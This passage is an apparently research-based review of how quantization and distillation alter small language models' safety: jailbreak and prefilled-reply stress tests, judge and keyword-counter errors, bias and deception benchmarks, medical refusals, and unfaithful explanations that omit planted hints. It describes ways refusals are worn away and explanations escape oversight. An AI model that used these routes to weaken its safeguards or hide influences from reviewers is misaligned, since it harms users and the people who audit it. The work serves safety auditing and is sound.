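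One test used 400 jailbreak prompts that Kaya had held back while designing the study, and each model wrote the opening of its own reply. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts and the 4-bit build with 34.8%. On 54 prompts only the original complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit build did. The 8-bit build's compliance rate was within 1.3 percentage points of the original's. With Llama Guard as a second judge, the 4-bit build's rate of unsafe replies was also lower than the original's, by 7.2 percentage points.

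The apparent improvement in safety came with more refusals of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. The 4-bit build refused 15.2% of 210 such requests, up from 9.5%. It refused 250 ordinary safe requests about as often as before. Quantization seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests written in a jailbreak style without making it better at recognising harm. The rise in over-refusal comes from only 22 changed answers in a comparison that Kaya hadn't planned, so it needs repeating.

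Qwen2.5-3B moved the other way, mainly in the stress test. When given eight tokens of a compliant reply, the original continued into harmful content on 18.0% of the requests and the 4-bit build on 24.2%. Without those tokens, the rates on the same requests were 1.6% and 4.3%. A milder, generic opening produced a smaller increase that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. On the held-out jailbreaks, the 4-bit build did not differ significantly from its original. Kaya treats the stress test as a measure of how firmly the model refuses, because anyone with the weights on their own machine can remove the safety training directly.

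Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either of the main tests, but an audit that stopped after the first 200 prompts would have wrongly reported a substantial loss of safety. On those prompts, the jailbreaks Kaya used while designing the study, the 4-bit build's compliance rate was 10 points higher, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tries. On the 400 held-out prompts, the rate was 3.8 points higher, which was not significant after correction. Audits with a few hundred prompts can therefore disagree even when their statistics are sound.

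### How much harm the judge missed

Qwen2.5-3B's measured shift depends heavily on who or what labels the replies. The 6.2-point figure comes from Kaya's judge, a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-14B. The shift was 11.0 points with Llama Guard's labels and 19.4 points with human labels.

The judge was usually right when it called a Qwen2.5-3B reply harmful, but it missed many other harmful replies. Across the original and 4-bit builds, it classified 21.1% of replies as harmful, compared with an estimated 38.3% based on the human labels. The main reason seems to be that Kaya cut replies off after 128 tokens. Many replies opened with something like a refusal and were cut off as they began to comply. In the human labels, a reply counted as harmful if it had clearly started to comply, whereas the judge tended to call it harmful only if the harmful content itself appeared. The judge and the human labels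 disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off replies and 12.9% of the finished ones.

The human figure is only a rough correction, however. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had found exactly one reply harmful, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which it had found neither harmful. Each of those 25 stands for about 16 prompts, so changing one label moves the estimate noticeably, and the 95% interval runs from 6.0 to 33.4 points. Kaya was also the only human rater, though the display hid which build had written which reply. The direction is well supported because all three sources of labels agree on it.

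No human labeled Llama-3.2-3B's replies to the jailbreaks. If the judge missed the same share of harmful replies in both builds, the true drop in compliance would be larger than the measured 10 points. Cut-off replies probably don't explain the drop, because it was the same size when Kaya tripled the limit on reply length for a subset of 150 prompts.

### Separating the size of the error from its pattern

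These shifts have two possible explanations. Refusal may be so fragile that any disturbance of that size would make Llama-3.2-3B refuse more and Qwen2.5-3B comply more. Audits would then disagree because they tested different models. Alternatively, the direction of each shift may depend on which weights the rounding raised and which it lowered. In that case, audits could disagree even on two 4-bit builds of the same model.

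Kaya separated the two by making 16-bit copies of each model with artificial errors:

1. Subtract the original weights from the 4-bit ones to get the real rounding error. Add that error to the original at 16 bits, and check that the shift reappears. If it does, the 4-bit arithmetic is not the cause.
2. Shuffle the errors within each block of 64 weights, so that the same errors fall on different weights.
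3. Replace the errors with random noise, scaled so that its overall size in each row of weights matches that of the real errors.
4. Mirror the error by reversing every sign, so that each weight the rounding had raised now falls by the same amount.
5. Add half the real error, and then double.

The table shows these steps applied to the five weights from the earlier rounding example (0.42, −0.18, 0.03, −0.60 and 0.31). It also shows Kaya's results as percentage-point changes from the original. A plus sign means that Qwen2.5-3B gave more harmful replies in the stress test, or that Llama-3.2-3B complied with more of the jailbreaks.

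| Version | Errors added to the five weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | −0.02, +0.02, −0.03, −0.04, +0.01 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error at 16 bits | the same | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +0.01, −0.04, −0.02, +0.02, −0.03 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise (three versions) | +0.04, −0.01, 0.00, +0.01, −0.04 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
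| Mirrored | +0.02, −0.02, +0.03, +0.04, −0.01 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half | −0.01, +0.01, −0.015, −0.02, +0.005 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double | −0.04, +0.04, −0.06, −0.08, +0.02 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The size of the error alone did not determine which way each model moved. The shuffled and random versions moved each model in both directions, rather than always the same way as the real build, and the six versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Mirroring the error reversed the sign of the estimated shift in both models, and the shift grew steadily as the error increased from half its original size to double.

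A simple linear model explains this. Suppose each weight has a small influence on refusal, and the total effect is the sum of each weight's influence times its error. Flipping the sign of every error then flips the sign of the total, and halving the errors halves it. Shuffling the errors among the weights pairs them with different influences, so the total can be positive, negative or near zero even though the errors are just as large.

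The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled versions all reduced compliance, on average by nearly half as much as the real build did. Its six artificial versions had a standard deviation of about 5 points, which puts the real build's −10.3 less than two standard deviations from their mean. Six versions are too few to show that real rounding is unusual.

The mirrored build provides better evidence. Neither mirrored result is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the real build's result. The average of Llama's real and mirrored shifts, (−10.3 + 3.7) ÷ 2 = −3.3 points, is the part that doesn't reverse when the error does. Up to a third of Llama's shift may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse more when its weights are disturbed, and the rest depends on the particular error.

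An audit of one 4-bit build tests only one error pattern, and other 4-bit formats produce very different ones. Kaya compared the default build's errors with those of MXFP4, a format with 4.25 bits per weight, and found them almost unrelated, with cosine similarities of about 0.1. MXFP4's errors were also larger. MXFP4 reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 16 points but did not change Qwen2.5-3B's stress-test results.

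### Why a likelihood check can miss the change

People who make quantized builds often check them by measuring the likelihood a build assigns to some reference text, and accept the build if that likelihood is barely lower than the original model's. Kaya used the original models' replies to 200 harmless prompts as the reference text.

Changes in token likelihood did not track changes in refusal. MXFP4 reduced Qwen2.5-3B's likelihood more than any other working format, making each token about 23% less probable on average, yet the stress test showed no shift. Llama-3.2-3B's standard 4-bit build lost only about 4% per token, the least of the three models, but had the largest change on the jailbreaks. The half-error version of Llama lost about 0.5% per token, which would probably be too small to notice in a routine check, but its jailbreak compliance was already 5.8 points lower.

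This is probably because the measure averages over every token of harmless replies, and for most of those tokens one candidate is far more probable than the rest. Refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, and an error can change those without making harmless text any less probable. No one distributes half-error builds, but the example shows that a real change in behaviour can come with only a small loss of likelihood.

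### AWQ on Llama-3.2-3B: two audits, two results

The two audits disagree most directly about the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that it refused 22.7 points less often than the original. Kaya found that it complied 1.0 point more often, with an interval from 3.0 points less to 4.8 points more.

| | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 plain harmful requests, 120 jailbreaks | 400 jailbreaks |
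| The original's behaviour | refused every prompt, by the judge's count | complied with 45% |
| Software | different programs for original and build | one program for both |
| Measure | share of replies that refuse | share of replies that do what the user asked |

The prompts probably explain much of the difference. The original model in Kadadekar's audit refused every prompt, so flips could only lower its refusal rate. The original in Kaya's audit complied with nearly half the prompts, so flips in both directions could cancel out. The wording of the attacks may also matter, because Kadadekar's entire drop in refusals seems to have come from the jailbreaks, and Kaya used a different collection. Kaya never tested this AWQ build on plain requests or in the stress test.

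The builds also differed. Kaya's AWQ build came from mlx-lm and used that program's own calibration text, while Kadadekar's came from other software and had slightly fewer bits per weight. Kaya's finding about error patterns implies that two such builds can behave differently even though both are called AWQ.

Differences between programs could also have inflated Kadadekar's loss, though probably not differences in their arithmetic. Kaya ran the 16-bit originals in both mlx-lm and llama.cpp, sent both programs the same tokens, and found no significant difference. Prompt formatting could still have contributed. Llama's chat template, for instance, inserts the current date, so Kaya fixed the date to keep runs comparable.

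Differences in what the audits measure cannot fully explain their disagreement. A vague reply that neither refuses nor helps lowers the refusal rate without raising compliance. Abbas and colleagues estimated how often that happens, using 520 harmful requests, eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, and a 4-bit format called NF4. Their keyword counter showed the refusal rate falling by 4.7 points. After correcting the count with human labels, they attributed about 2.6 of those points to harmful compliance, 1.0 to replies that neither refused nor did harm, and 1.1 to refusals the counter had missed. If Kadadekar's 22.7 points divided in the same way, about 13 would be harmful compliance, still far above the top of Kaya's interval.

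That correction is uncertain. It is based on 90 labelled replies to harmful requests, and the two raters often disagreed before settling on final labels. It also assumes that replies the automatic tools classify alike are equally likely to be harmful at 16 and 4 bits. If the 4-bit replies were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be harmful than 16-bit replies with the same classification, the estimated rise would disappear, and the labelled sample is too small to rule that out.

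As they stand, the two results don't contradict each other, because they describe different builds under different tests. Running Kadadekar's AWQ build and its 16-bit original in the same program on both sets of prompts would settle most of the question, but no one has done this.

### When the counter's errors change with the model

A counter that makes the same mistakes on both versions of a model can shrink a real change, but it cannot create one. Abbas and colleagues point out that this protection disappears if compression changes how often the counter errs. Let π be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the counter catches, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as refusals. The measured rate is then

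m = s · π + f · (1 − π)

Suppose the original model and its 4-bit build both refuse 80% of requests, and the counter wrongly counts 5% of non-refusals as refusals (f = 5%). It catches 90% of the original's refusals but only 70% of the build's, because the build words them differently. The measured refusal rates are then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 73% for the original and 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 57% for the build. The audit would show a 16-point drop even though both models refuse equally often.

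Automated counters can miss refusals for trivial reasons. Abbas and colleagues' first counter missed refusals from one model family because those models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe and the keyword list had a straight one. It also checked only the first 200 characters, so it missed refusals that came after a long preamble.

A pooled average can also hide changes in individual models. On 250 safe requests, the eight models' average refusal rate barely moved, from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% in NF4. But Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate rose by 22.4 points, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell by 15.2 points. Separate audits of these two models would have reached firm but opposite conclusions about over-refusal.

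The same study also tested Llama-3.2-1B, whose GPTQ build was Kadadekar's worst case, losing 44 points of refusal by the judge's count. Under NF4, the model's refusal rate on the 520 plain harmful requests changed by only 0.4 points, so storing it in 4 bits does not by itself destroy its refusals of plain requests. The comparison is less informative about jailbreaks, which Abbas and colleagues did not test. Kadadekar's 44-point loss is about 97 of 220 prompts, and all of those could be among the 120 jailbreaks.

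The audits agree on Q4_K_M. It barely changed refusal in Kadadekar's six models by the judge's count, and Kaya found no significant overall shift in the two models tested. One of those two, Qwen2.5-3B, did shift in an mlx-lm build with the same 5.00 bits per weight. Q4_K_M still changed the judge's label on 15.8% of the prompts in one of Kaya's models and 11.5% in the other.

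## Where short safety tests miss the damage: bias, deception and medical questions

The audits described so far mostly counted refusals of harmful requests. But a local assistant can also do harm when it answers an ordinary request, such as by adding a stereotype to advice about tenants or mishandling a medical emergency. Whether a test catches this harm depends on the task it gives the model.

Many multiple-choice tests don't require the model to write anything. The software picks the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still score well. In a refusal test, the model writes a reply but is scored only on whether it declined. In an open-ended test, a judge or a person reads the whole reply, and the score depends partly on who reads it. Researchers can also plant something in the prompt to influence the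 model's answer, ask the model to explain that answer, and check whether the explanation mentions the influence.

| Test format | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, scored by probability | lost knowledge, changed preferences among the listed answers | anything that goes wrong while the model writes |
| Refusal | harmful requests that the model no longer declines | harm in answers to acceptable requests |
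| Open-ended, graded | what the model adds, omits or fails to correct | whatever the grader overlooks |
| Explanation with a planted influence | silence about that influence | every other influence on the answer |

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) ran several of these formats on the same compressed models. In the study's first version, from July, Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98% of directly harmful requests at both 16 bits and about 1 bit per weight. It also chose the unbiased option in about 97% of multiple-choice questions. But a judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, found stereotypes in 24% to 27% of the compressed versions' open-ended answers.

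The open-ended prompts came from MBTP, a set of requests in eight languages. The requests mention social groups but don't ask for generalisations about them. In one, a landlord asks about tenants who pay late, some of whom are students and some middle-aged.

The July version had no open-ended results for the full-precision original, so readers could not tell how many of the stereotypes came from compression. Ferrara added that comparison in December. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the original Qwen endorsed a stereotype in 29.5% of its MBTP answers, and the original Gemma-4-31B did so in 31.0%. Compression added less than 3 percentage points, so more than nine-tenths of the stereotyping on this test was present before compression. The December rates cannot be compared with the July ones because Ferrara had changed the grading rules.

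Even before the revision, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) called the idea that compression increases bias "the less certain claim", because it depended on the judge. In the July data, changing the judge changed the measured rate of stereotypes far more than changing the precision did. With a small judge from Qwen's own family, the rate nearly doubled, from 4.2% of answers at about 5 bits per weight to 7.8% at about 1 bit. With Claude as the judge, it rose from 23.8% to 26.6%.

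### When models stop correcting the stereotype

The December version has stronger evidence of damage, which comes from a second test called CEB. In this test, the model must continue an article that opens with a stereotype. One article opens with the claim that strict beliefs and exclusionary practices isolate Bahá'ís from society. The original Qwen declined to continue and explained why the claim was false. Bonsai-27B, a 1-bit model trained from Qwen, continued the article and added that Bahá'í society had historically marginalised women.

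Ferrara counted a reply as a rebuttal if it declined to continue or corrected the stereotype in the text. Claude labelled the answers, and the table gives the percentage of all answers that did each.

| Version | Declined | Corrected | All rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 26.1 | 59.5 | 85.6 |
| Qwen Q4 | 27.4 | 59.6 | 87.0 |
| Qwen Q3 | 18.6 | 67.0 | 85.6 |
| Qwen IQ2 (2.8 bits per weight) | 17.3 | 43.6 | 60.9 |
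| Qwen IQ1_M | 9.7 | 22.2 | 31.9 |
| Bonsai-27B (1.1 bits) | 2.9 | 54.4 | 57.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, original | 10.6 | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| Gemma Q3 | 10.5 | 57.2 | 67.7 |
| Gemma IQ2 (2.2 bits) | 7.5 | 28.3 | 35.8 |

Down to 4 bits per weight, the rate at which stereotypes were rebutted stayed within 5 points of the original. At Q3, Qwen declined 7.5 points less often but corrected the text 7.5 points more often, so it rebutted as many stereotypes as before. A test that counted only refusals would have shown a 7.5-point drop.

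At 2.8 bits and below, rebuttals fell by 25 to 54 points. Qwen's IQ2 build only repeated the opening in 26% of its answers, which a user would quickly notice. Among the answers that continued the article, its rebuttals fell by only about 3 points, and its overall rate of endorsing stereotypes did not rise. Gemma's IQ2 build and Bonsai kept writing, and their endorsements rose by 17 and 20 points. Refusal and multiple-choice scores moved by only 3 to 8 points, so an operator relying on them would have had little warning. Bonsai's developers also trained it further, so lower precision may not be the only cause of its results.

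Bonsai also rebutted less often on MBTP, but its endorsements barely rose there, so counting only endorsements would miss the change. It tended to go along with loaded requests without stating a stereotype. For instance, a model that offers tips for dealing with a queer partner's "drama" doesn't challenge the premise, but it also asserts nothing about queer people.

The reliability of the CEB figures depends on the judge, Claude. A human annotator labelled 80 English answers, and Ferrara weighted the results to represent the full set. Claude and the annotator found nearly the same share of endorsements, 14% and 15%. But Claude labelled 76% of the answers as rebuttals, compared with the annotator's 47%, so the rebuttal rates in the table are probably too high. The declines could still be real if Claude overcounted equally in every build, but this can't be checked because the sample had no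 answers from the originals or from Gemma.

The result for Gemma in particular is less certain when a second judge, Gemini 4 Argon, is included. If an answer counts as a rebuttal only when both judges label it one, Gemma's loss at IQ2 shrinks from 28 points to 13, while Bonsai's remains about 30. But Gemini's labels were unstable. When it regraded 150 answers a day later, it removed 24 of its 75 endorsement labels. In the meantime, the program Ferrara used to reach Gemini had updated itself and was adding text before the grading prompt.

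### Why refusals might outlast other behaviour

The July version explains the uneven damage through decision margins, which Wu and colleagues also studied. If rounding adds random noise with standard deviation σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each bit removed doubles σ. Suppose σ is 0.5 at 4 bits, 1 at 3 bits and 2 at 2 bits. A decision with a margin of 1 then flips 2%, 16% and 31% of the time. One with a margin of 4 almost never flips at 4 or 3 bits, and flips only 2% of the time at 2 bits.

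Ferrara argues that refusals have wide margins because developers train them directly, while nobody trains a model not to volunteer stereotypes. This fits the finding by Hua and colleagues that uncertain answers flip most often. But some 4-bit builds in Kadadekar's audit lost their refusals, so refusals do not always have wide margins, at least in smaller models.

Reasoning before answering might let a model correct a bad start. In the July tests, it roughly halved Qwen's rate of stereotyped answers, as scored by the small judge, but made almost no difference in Gemma.

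### Bias scores that average out

Even an open-ended test can hide damage if it reports only an average. On average, across all the quantized models that Hua and colleagues tested, biased answers about men became 1.6% more common and biased answers about short people 1.1% less common. In individual builds, the changes reached +18.6% for men and −14.1% for short people. Larger models were no steadier than small ones, but lower precision caused more changes. Plain 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of the bias measures, while the 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%.

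The result also depends on which kind of bias a test measures. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found that quantization increased stereotyping and unfair decisions but made the models' text less toxic. An auditor who measured only toxicity would have concluded that quantization helped.

### Deception rises while instruction-following holds

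*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared the 16-bit Qwen3-4B with three compressed versions, one in AWQ and two in plain integer formats (INT8 and INT4). INT4 lowered the model's multiple-choice scores about as much on ethics and bias as on general knowledge. The results were less even on the written tests, where a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded 300 replies per test.

| Test | What the score counts | 16-bit (%) | INT4 (%) | Change (points) |
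|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | explicit instructions followed | 83.3 | 82.3 | −1.0 |
| WildChat | ordinary user requests handled well | 66.0 | 57.7 | −8.3 |
| DeceptionBench | requests to deceive that the model carries out | 42.7 | 53.7 | +11.0 |
| SORRY-Bench | harmful requests that the model carries out | 14.7 | 19.0 | +4.3 |

A team that checked only whether the INT4 build still followed instructions would have approved it. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that compression does the most damage when a request is vague or morally ambiguous. DeceptionBench has many such requests, while those in SORRY-Bench are more clearly unacceptable.

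The evidence for that explanation is thin. The team ran each test once and reported no confidence intervals. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the rise in deception runs from about 3 to 19 points, and the rise on SORRY-Bench could easily be due to chance. The deception result is also the largest of twelve comparisons, which makes it more likely to be an overestimate. Under AWQ, which also uses 4 bits, deception rose by only 2.7 points and compliance with harmful requests fell by 3.7.

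The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seems at first to have lost far more. At INT4, its rate of harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. But many of its replies had stopped making sense. Asked for an insult, it went round in circles about "insinuating". Agnihotri and colleagues measured this by counting the three-word sequences in each reply:

R = (total sequences − distinct sequences) / total sequences

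A reply counted as incoherent if more than 30% of its sequences repeated earlier ones in the same reply. For example, a reply with 100 sequences, 60 of them distinct, has 40% repeats. By this measure, the share of incoherent replies rose from 3.1% to 42%.

The judge counted 349 of the 450 INT4 replies as harmful compliance, but only 261 of the 450 were coherent, so at least 88 of the replies it counted as harmful were repetitive text. Coherent harmful replies made up between 36% and 58% of the INT4 total, compared with 54% to 57% for the original model. The 21-point rise in harmful compliance is therefore not evidence that the compressed model gave more usable harmful answers, and it may have given fewer. Some repetitive replies could still contain something harmful before the loop begins, but someone would have to read them to find out.

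The multiple-choice tests showed little of the collapse. The 1.7B model lost 2.6 points on a test of social bias and gained 3.0 on one of truthfulness, but its score for writing working code fell from 41.5% to 9.2%.

### Medical questions

Clinics often cannot send patient data to an outside server, which gives them a strong reason to run models locally. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, three of them adapted to medicine. They compared the 16-bit originals with 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ builds. They report changes as percentages of the original score, which makes some losses sound larger than they are, so the table converts the main 4-bit results to percentage points.

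| Test | Model | 16-bit (%) | 4-bit (%) | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, multiple choice | BioMistral-7B | 21.3 | 17.1 | 4.2 | 19.7% |
| MedMCQA, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 | 29.2 | 0.5 | 1.7% |
| MedQA, multiple choice | Med42-8B | 61.0 | 56.9 | 4.1 | 6.8% |
| HealthBench, open-ended | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.4 | 38.0 | 11.4 | 23.0% |
| HealthBench, emergencies only | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 21.2 | 7.7 | 26.8% |
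| MedSafetyBench, refusals | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 30.7 | 6.6 | 17.8% |
| MedSafetyBench, refusals | Meditron-7B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.9 | 28.3% |

The multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret because some models did no better than guessing. MedMCQA questions have four options, so guessing should yield about 25%, and BioMistral scored below that even before compression. Its 19.7% loss is therefore weak evidence of lost medical knowledge. Meditron's scores did not change at 4 bits on any of the three multiple-choice tests, but this is not evidence of robustness either. On Med-HALT, where half the items are correct and half are not, it scored exactly 50%, as would a model that always gave the same answer.

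HealthBench is closer to real use because it uses medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. However, each model graded its own answers, so Llama's loss of 11.4 points could mean that the 4-bit build gave worse advice or that it graded differently. Twagirayezu and Mitra suspect the grading when a score rises, as Med42's did by 9.3% at 4 bits, but the same doubt applies to the losses. They treat the emergency result, which comes from only 19 conversations, as preliminary.

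Twagirayezu and Mitra also gave each model 450 requests from MedSafetyBench, a collection of requests that would breach medical ethics. In their most striking result, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals dropped from 168 to 138, the largest loss in percentage points, while its multiple-choice scores fell by 0.7 points or less. They report that Qwen had the most robust accuracy and lost the most safety, though Meditron had no change in accuracy and lost a larger share of its refusals. But Meditron was close to guessing on two of the three accuracy tests and refused little to begin with.

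As in Kadadekar's audit, stable accuracy did not guarantee safety here, though the evidence is not strong. With 450 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the 6.6-point drop in refusals barely excludes zero. Some of that drop may also have come from refusals that were worded differently and missed by the keyword classifier. Results from one model cannot establish Twagirayezu and Mitra's conclusion that accuracy and safety are independent in general.

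The 8-bit builds did much better. None lost more than 1.9% of its original score on a multiple-choice test. That supports 8 bits as a starting point for a clinic, but the evidence comes mainly from multiple-choice questions, the format least likely to reveal a problem.

### Two repairs that moved the damage

Twagirayezu and Mitra tried to recover the accuracy lost at 4 bits. They first repeated the GPTQ compression using medical exam questions from MedQA as the calibration text instead of Wikipedia articles. Llama-3.1-8B's MedQA score then fell from 53.1% to 26.9%, about what guessing would give. Med42's MedQA score also fell, from 56.9% to 26.6%, while its MedMCQA score more than doubled, from 26.0% to 56.1%.

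Rounding the same weights differently cannot have added that much medical knowledge to Med42, so the new calibration text probably changed how the model chose or formatted its answers, in a way that suited one exam but not the other. If so, the drops and recoveries in these test scores partly reflect answering style rather than medical knowledge.

The second attempt used QLoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on top of the compressed ones. After training on 1,000 MedQA questions, four of the five models scored higher than their originals on MedMCQA but lower on MedQA, the exam they had trained on. BioMistral lost 23.9% of its original MedQA score. Twagirayezu and Mitra tested both repairs only on the two exams, so it is unknown whether either restored Qwen's refusals or removed more of them.

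### Explanations of the model's own answers

Some oversight relies on asking a model why it gave an answer. A doctor might accept a suggestion because the model's reasons look sound, and a reviewer might check the reasons for signs that something improper influenced a decision. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested how 8-bit and 4-bit compression affects such explanations in six models with 7 to 72 billion weights.

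The average losses were small, at up to 4.4% on measures of quality and up to 3.9% on measures of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what drove the answer. In one faithfulness test, the researchers added examples that nudged the model toward a particular answer and counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not reflect that nudge.

The 4-bit GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-14B did far worse than the average suggests. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it gave faithful explanations only 41.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the original model and 93.0% for the AWQ build. A second faithfulness measure compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. The GPTQ build scored better than the original on that measure, at 0.895 against 0.819, so an operator who used it alone would have missed the damage.

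People noticed a difference that automatic judges did not. Wang and colleagues asked 48 people to rate explanations for trustworthiness and coherence, and they rated those from compressed models up to 8.5% lower. Judge models rated the same explanations and largely agreed with one another, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with the human ones. The differences were subtle, and the judge models may have been responding to fluency and length. Human raters can also be misled, because a coherent explanation can persuade them without being faithful.

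Full-precision models also leave things out of their explanations. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured how often reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, acknowledge a hint placed in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. An operator who stores only the final answers to save space would lose that evidence, whatever the model's precision.

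At very low precision, the chain of thought can break down. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked its length, repeated phrases and whether it finished before the token limit. When models went from 16 bits to 2, more looping was associated with larger losses of accuracy (correlations of −0.85 and −0.88). Ordinary code can count repeated phrases without a judge model, so compression cannot weaken that check. But the check only detects broken reasoning, so it would miss a fluent chain of thought that leaves out the real reason for an answer.

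## Distilled and small models: what the student does not inherit

Unlike quantization, which is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, distillation is meant to change it. It trains a smaller student model on a larger teacher's outputs, which may make the student more useful but less likely to refuse. Developers also distil guard models and judges, but those only label text, while a distilled chat model has to help with some requests and refuse others.

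### How harmless examples can wear refusals away

Suppose a company wants its local assistant to follow instructions better. It takes a small chat model that already refuses harmful requests and trains it on ordinary questions, such as which percussion instruments are easy to learn. A larger model from the same family acts as the teacher. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used this training target:

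L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_KD

L_CE falls as the student gives more probability to a reference answer. L_KD measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives the next word a probability of 80% and the student gives it 40%, the logarithm of their ratio is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.69, and L_KD averages such terms over the teacher's answers. The constant α, here 0.5, sets the balance between L_CE and L_KD.

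Training adjusts the student's weights to make L as small as possible. Because every question in the data is harmless, L has the same value whether the student would refuse a request for a weapon or fulfil it. The student doesn't learn the teacher's refusals either, because the data contains no questions the teacher would refuse. Thousands of examples train the student to start answering at once. The same weights also produce the first few tokens of a refusal, and Qi and colleagues showed that much of a model's safety depends on those tokens. The training can therefore overwrite the student's earlier safety training without raising L.

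### Why the chat template makes it worse

Budathoki and colleagues tested this on three teacher-student pairs. The students were Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, and the teachers had 7 to 9 billion weights. The training data were 11,435 examples from Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

The team trained two versions of each student on the same instructions and responses. One version used the model's chat template, which adds special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the other used plain text. The tests always used the chat template, as a normal chat program would. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each student fulfilled on four benchmarks, according to automatic judges. The last column is a usefulness score, the average ROUGE-L on four sets of ordinary instructions.

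| Student | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 3.0 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| distilled, plain text | 3.1 | 6.0 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| distilled, chat template | 5.0 | 8.8 | 30.9 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, before | 0.0 | 1.5 | 16.0 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| distilled, plain text | 0.0 | 1.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| distilled, chat template | 4.0 | 6.5 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
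| Qwen2.5-3B, before | 0.0 | 2.8 | 36.3 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| distilled, plain text | 1.1 | 3.3 | 34.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| distilled, chat template | 5.9 | 11.0 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 |

In all twelve comparisons, the student trained with the chat template fulfilled more harmful requests than both the original and the plain-text version. The size of the increase depended heavily on the benchmark. Gemma's rate of fulfilling harmful requests tripled on SORRY-Bench but rose only from 0% to 4% on AdvBench, so a team that ran only AdvBench would have thought the problem was minor.

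Budathoki and colleagues suggest that the student learned to refuse in conversations with chat markers, so the markers became part of what triggers a refusal. Training on harmless data with the same markers then weakens that link. The gain in usefulness probably has a similar cause. Training in the chat format applies fully when the student is used in that format, whereas training in plain text only partly carries over.

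Tests in plain text support this reading. Without the chat markers, the students trained on plain text fulfilled 13 to 21 percentage points more of the SORRY-Bench requests than their originals did. Plain-text training had therefore left some damage that was hidden when the chat markers were present. A program on a local machine that applies the wrong template, or none, could expose it. The students trained with the chat template also got worse in plain text, with Gemma's fulfillment rate rising from 19.9% to 71.5%, so the markers do not fully explain the damage.

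The usefulness gain is less certain than it looks in the table. A student trained on Dolly may have raised its ROUGE-L score just by learning Dolly's style. On Vicuna, one of the four instruction sets, all three chat-template students scored lower than before.

One of the safety figures also looks like an outlier. Llama's rate on HarmBench was 29.8% after plain-text training, but about 12.5%, almost its original rate, when the team used two other versions of the distillation target. With the chat template, those versions still gave about 26%. Budathoki and colleagues use the 29.8% figure to argue against the simpler explanation that the plain-text students are safer merely because they learned less. Without that figure, the simpler explanation is still possible.

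The teacher may not cause most of the loss in safety. The team also trained students on the same reference answers, with the chat template but without a teacher, and these students' SORRY-Bench rates were within about 2 points of the distilled students' rates. On HarmBench, adding the teacher made results 17 points worse for Llama and 6 points worse for Gemma, but made no clear difference for Qwen. Further training on harmless data seems to do much of the damage by itself, so an operator who fine-tunes a local model on office documents has reason to expect a similar effect.

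Distillation with the chat template shifted the refusal direction more than quantization did in Kadadekar's builds, where it barely moved. The direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.75 for Llama and about 0.54 for the other two models. After plain-text distillation it was at least 0.97. The team computed the direction by contrasting harmful prompts with Dolly prompts, which the student was trained on, so some of the shift may come from a change in how the student handles Dolly prompts.

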